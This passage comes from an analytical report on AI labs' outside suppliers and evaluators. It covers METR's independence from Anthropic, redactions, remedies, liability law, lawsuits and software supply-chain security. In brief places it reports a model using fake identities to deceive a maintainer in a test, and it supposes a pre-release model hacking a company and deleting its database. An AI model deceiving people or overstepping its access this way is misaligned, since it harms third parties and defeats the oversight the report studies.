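Ownership can also give a supplier a conflict of interest. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. Other labs had to decide whether to keep sending their prompts and instructions to a company nearly half owned by a competitor.

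Several of Scale's customers left. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, but Reuters reported within days of the deal that Google was preparing to move the work elsewhere. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, although it had started winding that work down before the deal.

Scale said it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. It may well have done so, but its customers had no good way to check. Confidentiality rules can keep documents from an investor, but a founder who moves to a competitor still remembers what each customer was buying. A lab that had carefully vetted Scale in May had a very different supplier by the end of June.

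Mercor has a conflict of interest because it has planned to serve Chinese AI developers while continuing to work for American labs. Knowledge could pass between these customers even if Mercor shared no documents. A doctor who has spent months learning what one lab considers a good medical answer could use that experience on another lab's project, perhaps without noticing. A shared pool of labellers could therefore let Chinese developers learn from American work without distilling American models.

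Serving rivals also has an advantage. A supplier that gets 60% of its income from one lab has a strong reason not to annoy it, while one with ten equal customers could survive losing one over an honest report. Having more customers therefore makes it easier for a supplier to be candid, but harder to keep each customer's information secret. For an evaluator, the benefit probably outweighs the risk, provided it keeps each lab's material separate. A labelling supplier doesn't have much bad news to report about its customers, so they get less benefit in return for the extra risk.

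### METR's money and its terms with Anthropic

METR, which tests Anthropic's models and reviews its risk reports, publishes an unusual amount about its funding and contracts. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run from TED), several large foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. It earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

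METR does accept free tokens from the companies it evaluates, which let it use their models without paying. This access is worth a lot of money. Usage on a stolen METR key came to $600,000. Without the free tokens, METR would have to spend some of its donations on buying access from these companies.

METR's rights have also grown. It ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it asked people not to call those tests audits.

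In October 2026, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misaligned models. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and method after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem. If a lab blocked one review in five, the public would see only the four it accepted, and the reviewers could truthfully say in each that the lab had removed nothing.

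That review used the old terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

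Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture also works for a rival, OpenAI, reviewing flagged content.

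METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under this approach, METR has the right to disclose whether a company has removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material.

METR used that right in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

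Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

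Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the risks worse. But publishing it could also help competitors, so Anthropic would want to hide it for commercial reasons too, and a reader can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety.

The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Redactions on this scale can be avoided. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of the companies removed anything important to the conclusions, except where METR pointed it out.

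### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) finds the comparison absurd because bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic can tell METR to leave.

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would probably have to decline the audit. METR is also small, with about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

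Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, paid for the programme. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to go to METR, but admits there is no proof.

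The objection about funding is weaker than the one about size, because the funding chain is long and $10 million is modest beside the $71 million that METR announced in August. Two and a half people can investigate one question about a company like Anthropic, but they can't watch what all its staff are doing. The social ties are a real problem too, since a conflict-of-interest policy can't stop people from going easy on their friends. METR itself conceded in an earlier review that its methods would not work against a developer that deliberately tried to game them.

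The best evidence in METR's defence is its published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

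Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR could have dropped the criticism by reviewing only the improved version. Instead, it published reviews of both versions and recommended that people read the original one.

METR was critical again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

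This disagreement also shows what an outsider with access can find. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

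Gujarat's auditors reported false pollution readings just below the legal limit. Anthropic's case was also a close call, but its statement matched its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The public version left out how close the call was, and people who hadn't read the private report knew only because METR told them.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but wrong to treat the arrangement as worthless, because METR has repeatedly told the public things that Anthropic would probably have preferred to leave out. Nobody has seen how Anthropic would react to a much worse finding. In both the May and November reviews, METR criticised the company's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low, so neither review gave Anthropic much reason to hold back a model. The news that its models are improving twice as fast may even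 have pleased some investors.

### Which remedies would help?

Gujarat's reforms dealt with who picked, paid and checked the auditors. AI evaluators also have to negotiate over what they may publish.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lab picks the most lenient evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified |
| Pooled payment | One lab controls an evaluator's income | The lab still controls access |
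| Back-checks | Careless or slanted work goes unnoticed | The second evaluator needs access too |
| Publication rights | A lab buries a critical report | The lab can refuse to work with the evaluator again |
| Disclosed redactions | Readers assume they have seen everything | They can't judge the missing evidence |

Back-checks are the easiest place to start. A lab can relabel a random sample of a supplier's work, send a few test forgeries through an identity checker with the supplier's agreement, or run a filter on a private set of messages. It can do all of this without its competitors' permission. In the labelling example, raising the lab's chance of noticing the missing reviews from 10% to 30% would make cheating unprofitable for the supplier.

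Evaluations are harder to repeat. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It would be easier to have another evaluator regrade a random fifth of the saved transcripts, which would catch honest mistakes as well as bias. METR's estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do fell by about half when people reread the results.

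Pooled payment would help commercial testers more than METR, which already refuses the labs' money, though the pool could pay for METR's tokens. Somebody would have to run random assignment, and the labs would have to agree in advance to accept whichever evaluator they got. With only three qualified evaluators, a lab would still get the most lenient one a third of the time. More importantly, though, that evaluator would no longer win extra work by being lenient. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

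Publication rights matter most when the evidence is hard to interpret. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the labs. In Cotra's view, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this, although it left out the prompts and code. The November assessment fell well short because Anthropic had removed so much.

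A lab and an evaluator could let a neutral referee settle disputed redactions by reading each passage and deciding whether it falls into one of the agreed categories. Anthropic could still protect its research methods, but it would no longer have the final say on its own redactions. The referee would need to understand the material, keep it secret and not work for a competitor. Such a person would be hard to find, though probably no harder than a good evaluator.

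A short contract can also discourage an evaluator from reporting bad news. METR's contract to investigate the four hacking incidents had an initial term of eight weeks. An evaluator with so short a term may have to ask for an extension just as it is deciding how to word its findings. Criticizing the lab would be much safer under a two- or three-year contract that the lab could not end early in response to a critical report.

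## Who is answerable when a supplier fails?

When a supplier fails, the lab usually has to answer to its users and to regulators, and it can then try to recover its losses from the supplier. Outsiders who get hurt are in a weaker position because they have no contract to rely on, and the AI safety laws in California and New York give them no right to sue.

### What the contract settles

Labs keep most of their supplier contracts private. But OpenAI and Anthropic publish the data-processing terms they offer to business customers, and such contracts tend to follow the same pattern. In the published terms the lab is the supplier, so a company like TaskUs, which is on OpenAI's sub-processor list, is a fourth party to the customer. The list shows customers who else may handle their data.

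| Clause | What it typically requires | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | The supplier tells the customer "without undue delay" or within a fixed number of hours | The clock starts only when the supplier notices the breach |
| Audit | The customer can read security certificates and sometimes inspect the supplier | A yearly inspection would probably miss a server left open for twelve days |
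| Liability cap | The supplier pays at most some multiple of its annual fees | A small contract can give access to very sensitive data |
| Deletion | The supplier deletes or returns the data when the contract ends | The data can pile up for years before then |

The contract's cap on the supplier's liability often matters most. Suppose a lab pays a supplier $500,000 a year, the cap is one year's fees, and a data breach costs the lab $20 million. The lab can recover at most 2.5% of its loss from the supplier. Contracts often set a higher cap for data breaches, but even five years' fees would cover only 12.5%.

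A supplier may also lack the money to cover a client's losses. Sama, the Kenyan outsourcing firm, was closing down by November 2026, so a promise from Sama to cover them may now be worth very little. Fourth parties are even harder to hold to account, because free software usually comes with a licence that disclaims all liability.

### Europe's split between controllers and processors

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Claude's identity checks, Anthropic sets the rules on use and retention, so it is the controller, and Persona is the processor.

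The law requires the controller to have a written contract under which the processor follows the controller's instructions, keeps the data secure, gets permission before bringing in other processors, accepts audits, and deletes or returns the data at the end. These requirements account for much of the standard contract.

A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. European regulators generally treat a controller as aware once its processor has informed it, so a slow supplier can delay notice to both the regulator and the people affected. The controller can report in stages, which helps when the supplier takes weeks to work out whose data was affected,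 as Mixpanel did.

A person who suffers harm can claim compensation from either the controller or the processor. If both are responsible, each can be liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. The processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions, so the controller is usually easier to claim against.

A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. It is debatable whether this happens when an identity checker uses selfies collected for one customer to improve fraud detection for all its customers. The supplier could call this part of the service, but a user who only wanted access to a chatbot might disagree.

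### Face scans in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is unusually strong because it lets people sue without showing that anyone misused their data. Before a company scans someone's face geometry, it must explain in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get the person's written consent. The company must delete the scan once its purpose has been served or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

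That deadline probably explains why Persona's clause on face scans uses a period of three years from the user's last interaction. But three years is the outer limit. If the only purpose of the scan was to check a passport against a selfie, a plaintiff could argue that the purpose ended the same day.

The Act allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person generally count once. If a lab's supplier scanned 10,000 people in Illinois without valid consent, the claims could total $10 million to $50 million.

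Suppliers can face these claims as well as their customers. In 2020 a federal court in Illinois let workers sue Kronos, which supplied fingerprint time clocks to their employers. It is less clear whether a lab "possesses" a scan that its staff can view only on the supplier's platform. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, which would help a plaintiff argue that Anthropic possesses them.

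### Must anyone report an incident in a supplier's test?

In California and New York, usually not. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the form set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in almost the same words:

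- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The model must have contributed materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or gets hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

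The known attacks from Irregular's test environment don't seem to meet any of these definitions. They caused no reported injuries, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The definition that covers deception requires a model to deceive the developer, so it doesn't cover Mythos 5 using fake identities to fool a software maintainer in the UK institute's test. Read literally, that definition might also exclude a model that hides its behaviour from an outside tester.

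California's SB 53 exempts incidents during evaluations from its reporting duty only if they involve deception and the test was designed to elicit it. If a model killed someone during an ordinary hacking test, the developer would have to report it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, overstates this exception when it describes the duty as covering a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation. The state's emergency office did tell Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

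If an incident qualifies, the lab must report it. The supplier has no duty to report unless it also develops such models, although both states let members of the public file reports.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the lab discovers the incident | 72 hours after the lab determines that it happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
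| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General |

A supplier's delay in reporting an incident can also delay the lab's report to regulators. Suppose a tester discovers a reportable incident and tells the lab ten days later. If the lab's deadlines run only from then, it could report to New York as late as day 13 and to California as late as day 25. A contract requiring the tester to notify the lab within a day would move those dates to day 4 and day 16. A regulator could argue that the tester's knowledge counts as the lab's, but neither state's law settles the point. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises businesses that buy AI to consider incident-notification clauses, and labs need them in their contracts with testers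 at least as much.

New York's law also explicitly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as letting developers qualify their liability by pointing to what third parties controlled. That may help a lab in a lawsuit over damage, but it doesn't seem to excuse a late report, because the lab has the duty to report no matter who misconfigured the network.

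### Duties that come from a lab's own promises

A large lab can break SB 53 or the RAISE Act by failing to follow its own published safety framework, even if no critical incident occurs. The framework must cover how the lab uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it responds to critical incidents. A lab could face a penalty if it promises in its framework that outside testers will use sealed networks and then doesn't make sure they do, which gives labs a reason to keep their promises vague.

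Sending a model to a tester isn't "deployment" under either law, so a lab can do it before publishing the report that must accompany a new model. In that report, the lab must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If the lab repeats a tester's results and they turn out to be wrong, it has a defence as long as it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Those conditions would be harder to prove if the lab had ignored warning signs about the tester.

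SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. The definition doesn't specify who the employer must be. An outside tester's employees could argue that it includes them, and they have a stronger claim than independent contractors, but the rest of the section reads as if the legislature had the lab's own staff in mind.

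The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A lab with a model in the highest-risk class should bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the lab can't find a suitable evaluator. The lab should also protect unreleased models from outside attackers and insiders. Both commitments still apply when the lab hires a supplier.

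The code's reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Serious harm to property can count even if the damage is far below $1 billion. An attack on a real company during a test is therefore much more likely to be reportable in Europe, but it is unsettled how the rules apply to a model that isn't yet on the European market. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but Meta still has duties under the AI Act, the law that the code helps companies follow.

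Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could ask to see a tester's network checks instead of accepting the lab's description of them. But unless the rules on independence prevent it, the lab will choose and pay the auditor, as it does its other suppliers.

### The lawsuits against Mercor

Contractors began suing Mercor the day after it disclosed the breach. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action in federal court in Northern California on 1 April 2026, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect more than 40,000 people and had relied on LiteLLM without enough monitoring. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

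The claims against Mercor include negligence, breach of an implied contract, invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. The implied-contract claim is that Mercor promised to protect people's documents when it asked for them, even if no written clause required it to. A suit filed on 21 April also alleges that Mercor violated federal rules by sharing applicants' background checks with partners, according to the Wall Street Journal text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

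ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Mercor as the only defendant in Gill's case. Suing only Mercor makes sense for a plaintiff, because Mercor collected the documents and has money. LiteLLM's developers had no dealings with Mercor's contractors, and it would be hard to show that the labs owed the contractors a duty to secure Mercor's computers.

A lawsuit over a breach at Episource, which works for health insurers and providers, suggests how Mercor and its clients might defend themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Episource Data Breach Class Action Gets Significantly Narrowed* (2026) reports that a California court dismissed many of Episource's customers from the case because it had no jurisdiction over them. That argument would do little for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which have their headquarters in Northern California. The court also dismissed most of the named plaintiffs because it lacked jurisdiction over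 their claims.

Mercor may have a better option in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the claim. In January 2025 the federal court now hearing the Mercor cases sent Tesla workers' claims over a data breach to arbitration because of their contract terms (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025)). A person whose claim is worth a few hundred dollars may not bother to file alone, but thousands of people filing at once can be expensive for a company. The claims-recruiting site ClaimsHero is already inviting Mercor contractors to bring individual arbitration claims. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether Mercor is liable.

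### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Two lawsuits in Kenya test whether a technology company can be answerable for how a supplier treats its workers. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta ended its moderation work with Sama. They allege that they were unfairly dismissed and that Meta told its next supplier, Majorel, not to hire them.

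Meta argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* reports that a judge in the second case held at an early stage that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. The court ordered Meta to provide psychiatric and other care. Mediation then failed, and in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

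In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed. A judge declined to pause the moderators' case while Meta sought to take the question to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about a sworn statement. According to the moderators, the statement contains a misleading claim that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. More than four years after Motaung sued, the court has not ruled on whether Meta is liable.

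The "true employer" reasoning could make it awkward for AI labs to keep their prompts and answers secret. A lab that makes contractors use its own labelling platform keeps this data off the supplier's computers, but it also gains more control over the work, and the Kenyan judge treated that kind of control as evidence of employment.

In a new case closer to AI training, 30 workers have sued Meta and Sama for about $28 million (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One says the job was to label images and audio, including sexual and violent material, some of it recorded by Meta's smart glasses. The workers also want the court to void their non-disclosure agreements, which bound them even after they left. If it does, labs could find it harder to stop labelling suppliers' staff from speaking publicly about the work.

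Meta's use of a supplier in Kenya also affected a hate speech case. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed the petition. Sama, which ran the centre, stopped the work three months after the filing, but the case continued. The court was due to hear arguments about new evidence on 12 November.

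Sama's closure makes it more important whether Meta is also answerable, because a ruling against Sama alone could leave the workers with little if Sama's remaining assets can't cover an award. The Oversight Lab, a campaign group that Ngugi quotes, argues that the outsourcing model leaves workers pursuing the contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work.

### One accident, layer by layer

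In a hypothetical case, a Californian lab sends a tester a pre-release model with some safeguards off. The tester has left a route to the internet open, and the lab hasn't checked for one. The model breaks into the systems of an unrelated Californian company, copies 2,000 customers' records and deletes a database. The company loses $3 million.

The contract sets out what the lab and the tester owe each other. It may require the tester to seal the network and report incidents within a day, but cap the tester's liability at $600,000. The injured company never agreed to that cap, so the cap can't limit the company's claim against the tester.

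Under data-protection law, the injured company may have to notify its customers, although it did nothing to start the attack. If some customers are in Europe and the GDPR applies, the company's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when it learns of the breach, which may be when the lab calls. The stolen records are now in the tester's logs, and probably in the lab's transcripts too. The tester and the lab need to restrict access to the records and eventually delete them, but investigators may need them first. It is unclear who counts as the controller of data that no person decided to collect.

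AI safety law adds little in the United States. A loss of $3 million with no injuries is far below the thresholds in California and New York. The lab might still face a penalty if it broke a promise in its safety framework. In Europe the lab may have to report the attack, though it is unclear whether that duty covers unreleased models.

The injured company's remaining option is to sue, most naturally for negligence. It would have to show that the lab and the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused its loss. The open network is good evidence of carelessness. The duty is harder to prove, because California often refuses negligence claims for purely financial losses. The company would argue that deleting a database damages property, but courts may not all agree. American hacking law fits poorly because it mostly covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at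 the lab or the tester meant to break in.

Suppose the company wins, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the tester, 30% on the lab and 10% on the company itself for a weak password. Its award falls by 10%, to $2.7 million. In California, each defendant can be liable for all of a financial loss like this, so the company can collect the full $2.7 million from the lab. The lab then tries to recover the tester's two-thirds share.

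| | Lab finally pays | Tester finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No liability cap | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Cap of $600,000 that covers this claim | $2.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Tester is bankrupt and uninsured | $2.7 million | Nothing |

Because the lab agreed to the cap when it hired the tester, it pays more than twice what its share of the fault would suggest.

### Should the lab, the supplier or both pay?

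The case for holding the lab liable is that it built the model, chose to have it tested with safeguards off, and will profit if the release goes well. It can also change the model's behaviour, which no tester can. Anthropic's replays suggest that a better-behaved model might have left real companies alone even with the network open. Some lawyers would treat tests of dangerous models like blasting with explosives, where a company can be liable for harm even if it was careful. Courts haven't settled whether that doctrine applies to AI.

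A lab would reply that it can't inspect every part of a supplier's operations. If it were liable for every mistake the supplier made, it might bring its tests in-house, and the public would lose the independent check.

The supplier ran the network and could have found the open connection in minutes, which is a good reason to make it pay. But many testers are small. METR has about 35 staff, and a single large judgment could close an organisation of that size. If only the supplier were liable, a lab could also save money by hiring a tester with few assets and asking few questions.

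Holding both liable to the injured company is the most sensible of the three options. The company shouldn't have to work out who misunderstood whom about a network it never knew existed, especially when, as with Irregular and Anthropic, neither side has publicly explained the misunderstanding. The lab and the tester can divide the bill afterwards, and because both are liable, each has a reason to check the connection. The main objection is that a tester with 5% of the fault could have to pay everything if the lab refused. That is unlikely with a lab as rich as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the contract can require the lab to cover any claim beyond the tester's share.

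## What can a lab do so that it has to trust suppliers less?

A lab can share less with its suppliers, check their work and set-up, keep a replacement ready and monitor for problems itself. The evidence for these practices comes mostly from incidents in which one missing step made the damage possible. Hardly anyone has run controlled trials, so it is easier to say that a step would have helped in a past incident than to predict how much it will help in a future one.

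### Send less, for less time

A lab can protect data from a breach at a supplier most reliably by not sending it. An identity checker has to see a person's passport, but it doesn't need their account name or the feature they asked for. The lab can send a random reference number instead and keep the list that links numbers to accounts. Someone who stole the supplier's data would still get the passports, but couldn't tell who had applied to use a model that is good at hacking. The Mixpanel breach is fairly good evidence for this approach, since Mixpanel held little data for the attacker to take.

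A lab can also split a task so that no supplier sees all of it. One labelling firm might get the rules on self-harm and another the rules on hacking. Splitting works badly when the pieces only make sense together. For example, a reviewer who sees only one message from a conversation can't tell whether a groomer or an older sister wrote it.

Deletion is harder to check, because the lab usually has only the supplier's word for it. With the supplier's agreement, the lab could enter an invented customer into the system and ask for that customer's record after the deletion date. If the supplier returns the record, deletion has failed, but even if it doesn't, a copy may remain in a backup.

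Credentials should expire quickly and give access to as little as possible. The LiteLLM key that someone published by accident in May still worked 136 days later. If it had expired after 30 days, it would have stopped working more than three months before the attacker tried it. An intruder who still has access can often steal the next key too, so limits on use also help. The thief who took METR's key ran up about $600,000 in charges in three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR couldn't set a spending limit, but the AI company that issued the key presumably could have. A limit of $2,000 a day would have kept the total to about $42,000.

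A lab can limit its testers' access too much. If it gives them almost nothing, it has little to fear from a breach at their end, but it won't learn much from their reports. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds some inside information, and white-box access can include the model's weights. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, studied how to give outsiders such access securely. According to a summary by Smart Thinking, RUSI recommends not letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical tests.

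### Keeping out a malicious update

The LiteLLM release that led to the Mercor breach was online for about 40 minutes, so luck decided who installed it. A build pipeline that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about a 3% chance of hitting those 40 minutes. A pipeline that fetched it every half hour was certain to. Companies can depend less on luck by taking these steps:

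1. **Fix the versions.** The company keeps a lock file that lists the exact version of every library its program uses, including the libraries that those libraries need. The file should also contain a hash of each one, which changes if anyone alters the contents. The installer then refuses anything that doesn't match.
2. **Delay updates.** The company accepts a new version only after, say, seven days, by which time someone else may have found the malware. A named person can approve an urgent security fix sooner.
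3. **Check signed builds.** The service that builds a library records which source code it used, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Before installing the library, the company's software checks the signature and confirms that the record names the right project.
4. **Keep a component list.** Engineers call this a software bill of materials. It lists what a product contains, so that the company can search it when news of a bad release breaks.
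5. **Block outgoing traffic.** Malware that steals a password still has to send it somewhere. Anthropic has set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

NIST, the US standards agency, covers much of this in its Secure Software Development Framework. It recommends that software producers protect their code and build systems, check the outside components they use, and record where those components came from. It describes the results to aim for and lets each company choose its methods.

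SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework that began at Google, sets more specific requirements for builds. At level 1, a package comes with a record of how it was built. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents individual build steps from accessing the signing key. LiteLLM's pipeline in March was far from this degree of isolation, because the security scanner could read the publishing passwords.

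The table applies four of these steps to the attacks of 2026. The middle column covers Trivy's companion tool, whose version labels the attackers moved.

| Step | LiteLLM in March, online for 40 minutes | Trivy's moved labels | LiteLLM in October, online for under two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version number | Stops it, unless someone upgrades during the 40 minutes | Fails, because the number stayed the same | Stops it, with the same exception |
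| Exact version and hash | As above | Stops it | As above |
| Seven-day delay | Stops it | Fails, because the labels were old | Stops it |
| Signed build record | Stops it if LiteLLM signs its builds and the customer checks | Depends on what the pipeline checks | Probably fails |
| Component list | Fails, but shows who has a problem | Fails | Fails, but shows who has a problem |

The evidence for using fixed versions is strong, since they protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. Waiting even one day before installing new versions would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM releases. Longer delays leave known flaws unpatched for longer, and some malware is still undetected when the delay ends. In 2024 a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was in public releases for about five weeks before an engineer noticed it.

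Security firms install new packages to inspect them, as they apparently did with the one that Mythos 5 published. They could therefore still discover malware if every company waited a week to install new packages, though there would be fewer users to help find it.

There is less evidence that signed builds work. A signed build comes with a record of where the package came from. The March attackers published with stolen passwords, so they would have struggled to produce a valid record from LiteLLM's build service. But signing doesn't help when an attacker can use the supplier's own release process. In October, the attacker requested and approved the release through LiteLLM's process, so the record would probably have shown nothing wrong.

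A component list couldn't have kept either release out, but it could have sped up the response. In October, customers had less than three hours to replace their keys, and a company with a good list could have found every affected machine in minutes. The list might still have omitted Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers used to check their product but did not ship inside it.

A lab can apply these steps to its own software, but for Mercor's it can only require them in the contract and ask to see the lock files.

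### What a SOC 2 report is worth

Suppliers often answer questions about security with a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security. The supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system does its job completely and accurately). In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the supplier's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

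A clean Type 2 report is decent evidence that a supplier has ordinary controls, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, and mostly follows them. But auditors test samples. If 1% of a labelling firm's former contractors still had their logins and the auditor checked 25 former contractors, the chance of finding even one who still had a login would be about 22%.

The audit report usually doesn't assess how well the supplier does its safety work. For example, an auditor may confirm that a tester reviews its firewall settings every quarter without trying to reach the internet from inside a hacking test. The auditor also doesn't normally check whether labels are right or how many forged passports get through an identity check. A supplier can leave its own suppliers' controls out of the report, and free software like LiteLLM may not appear in it. The supplier also picks and pays the auditor.

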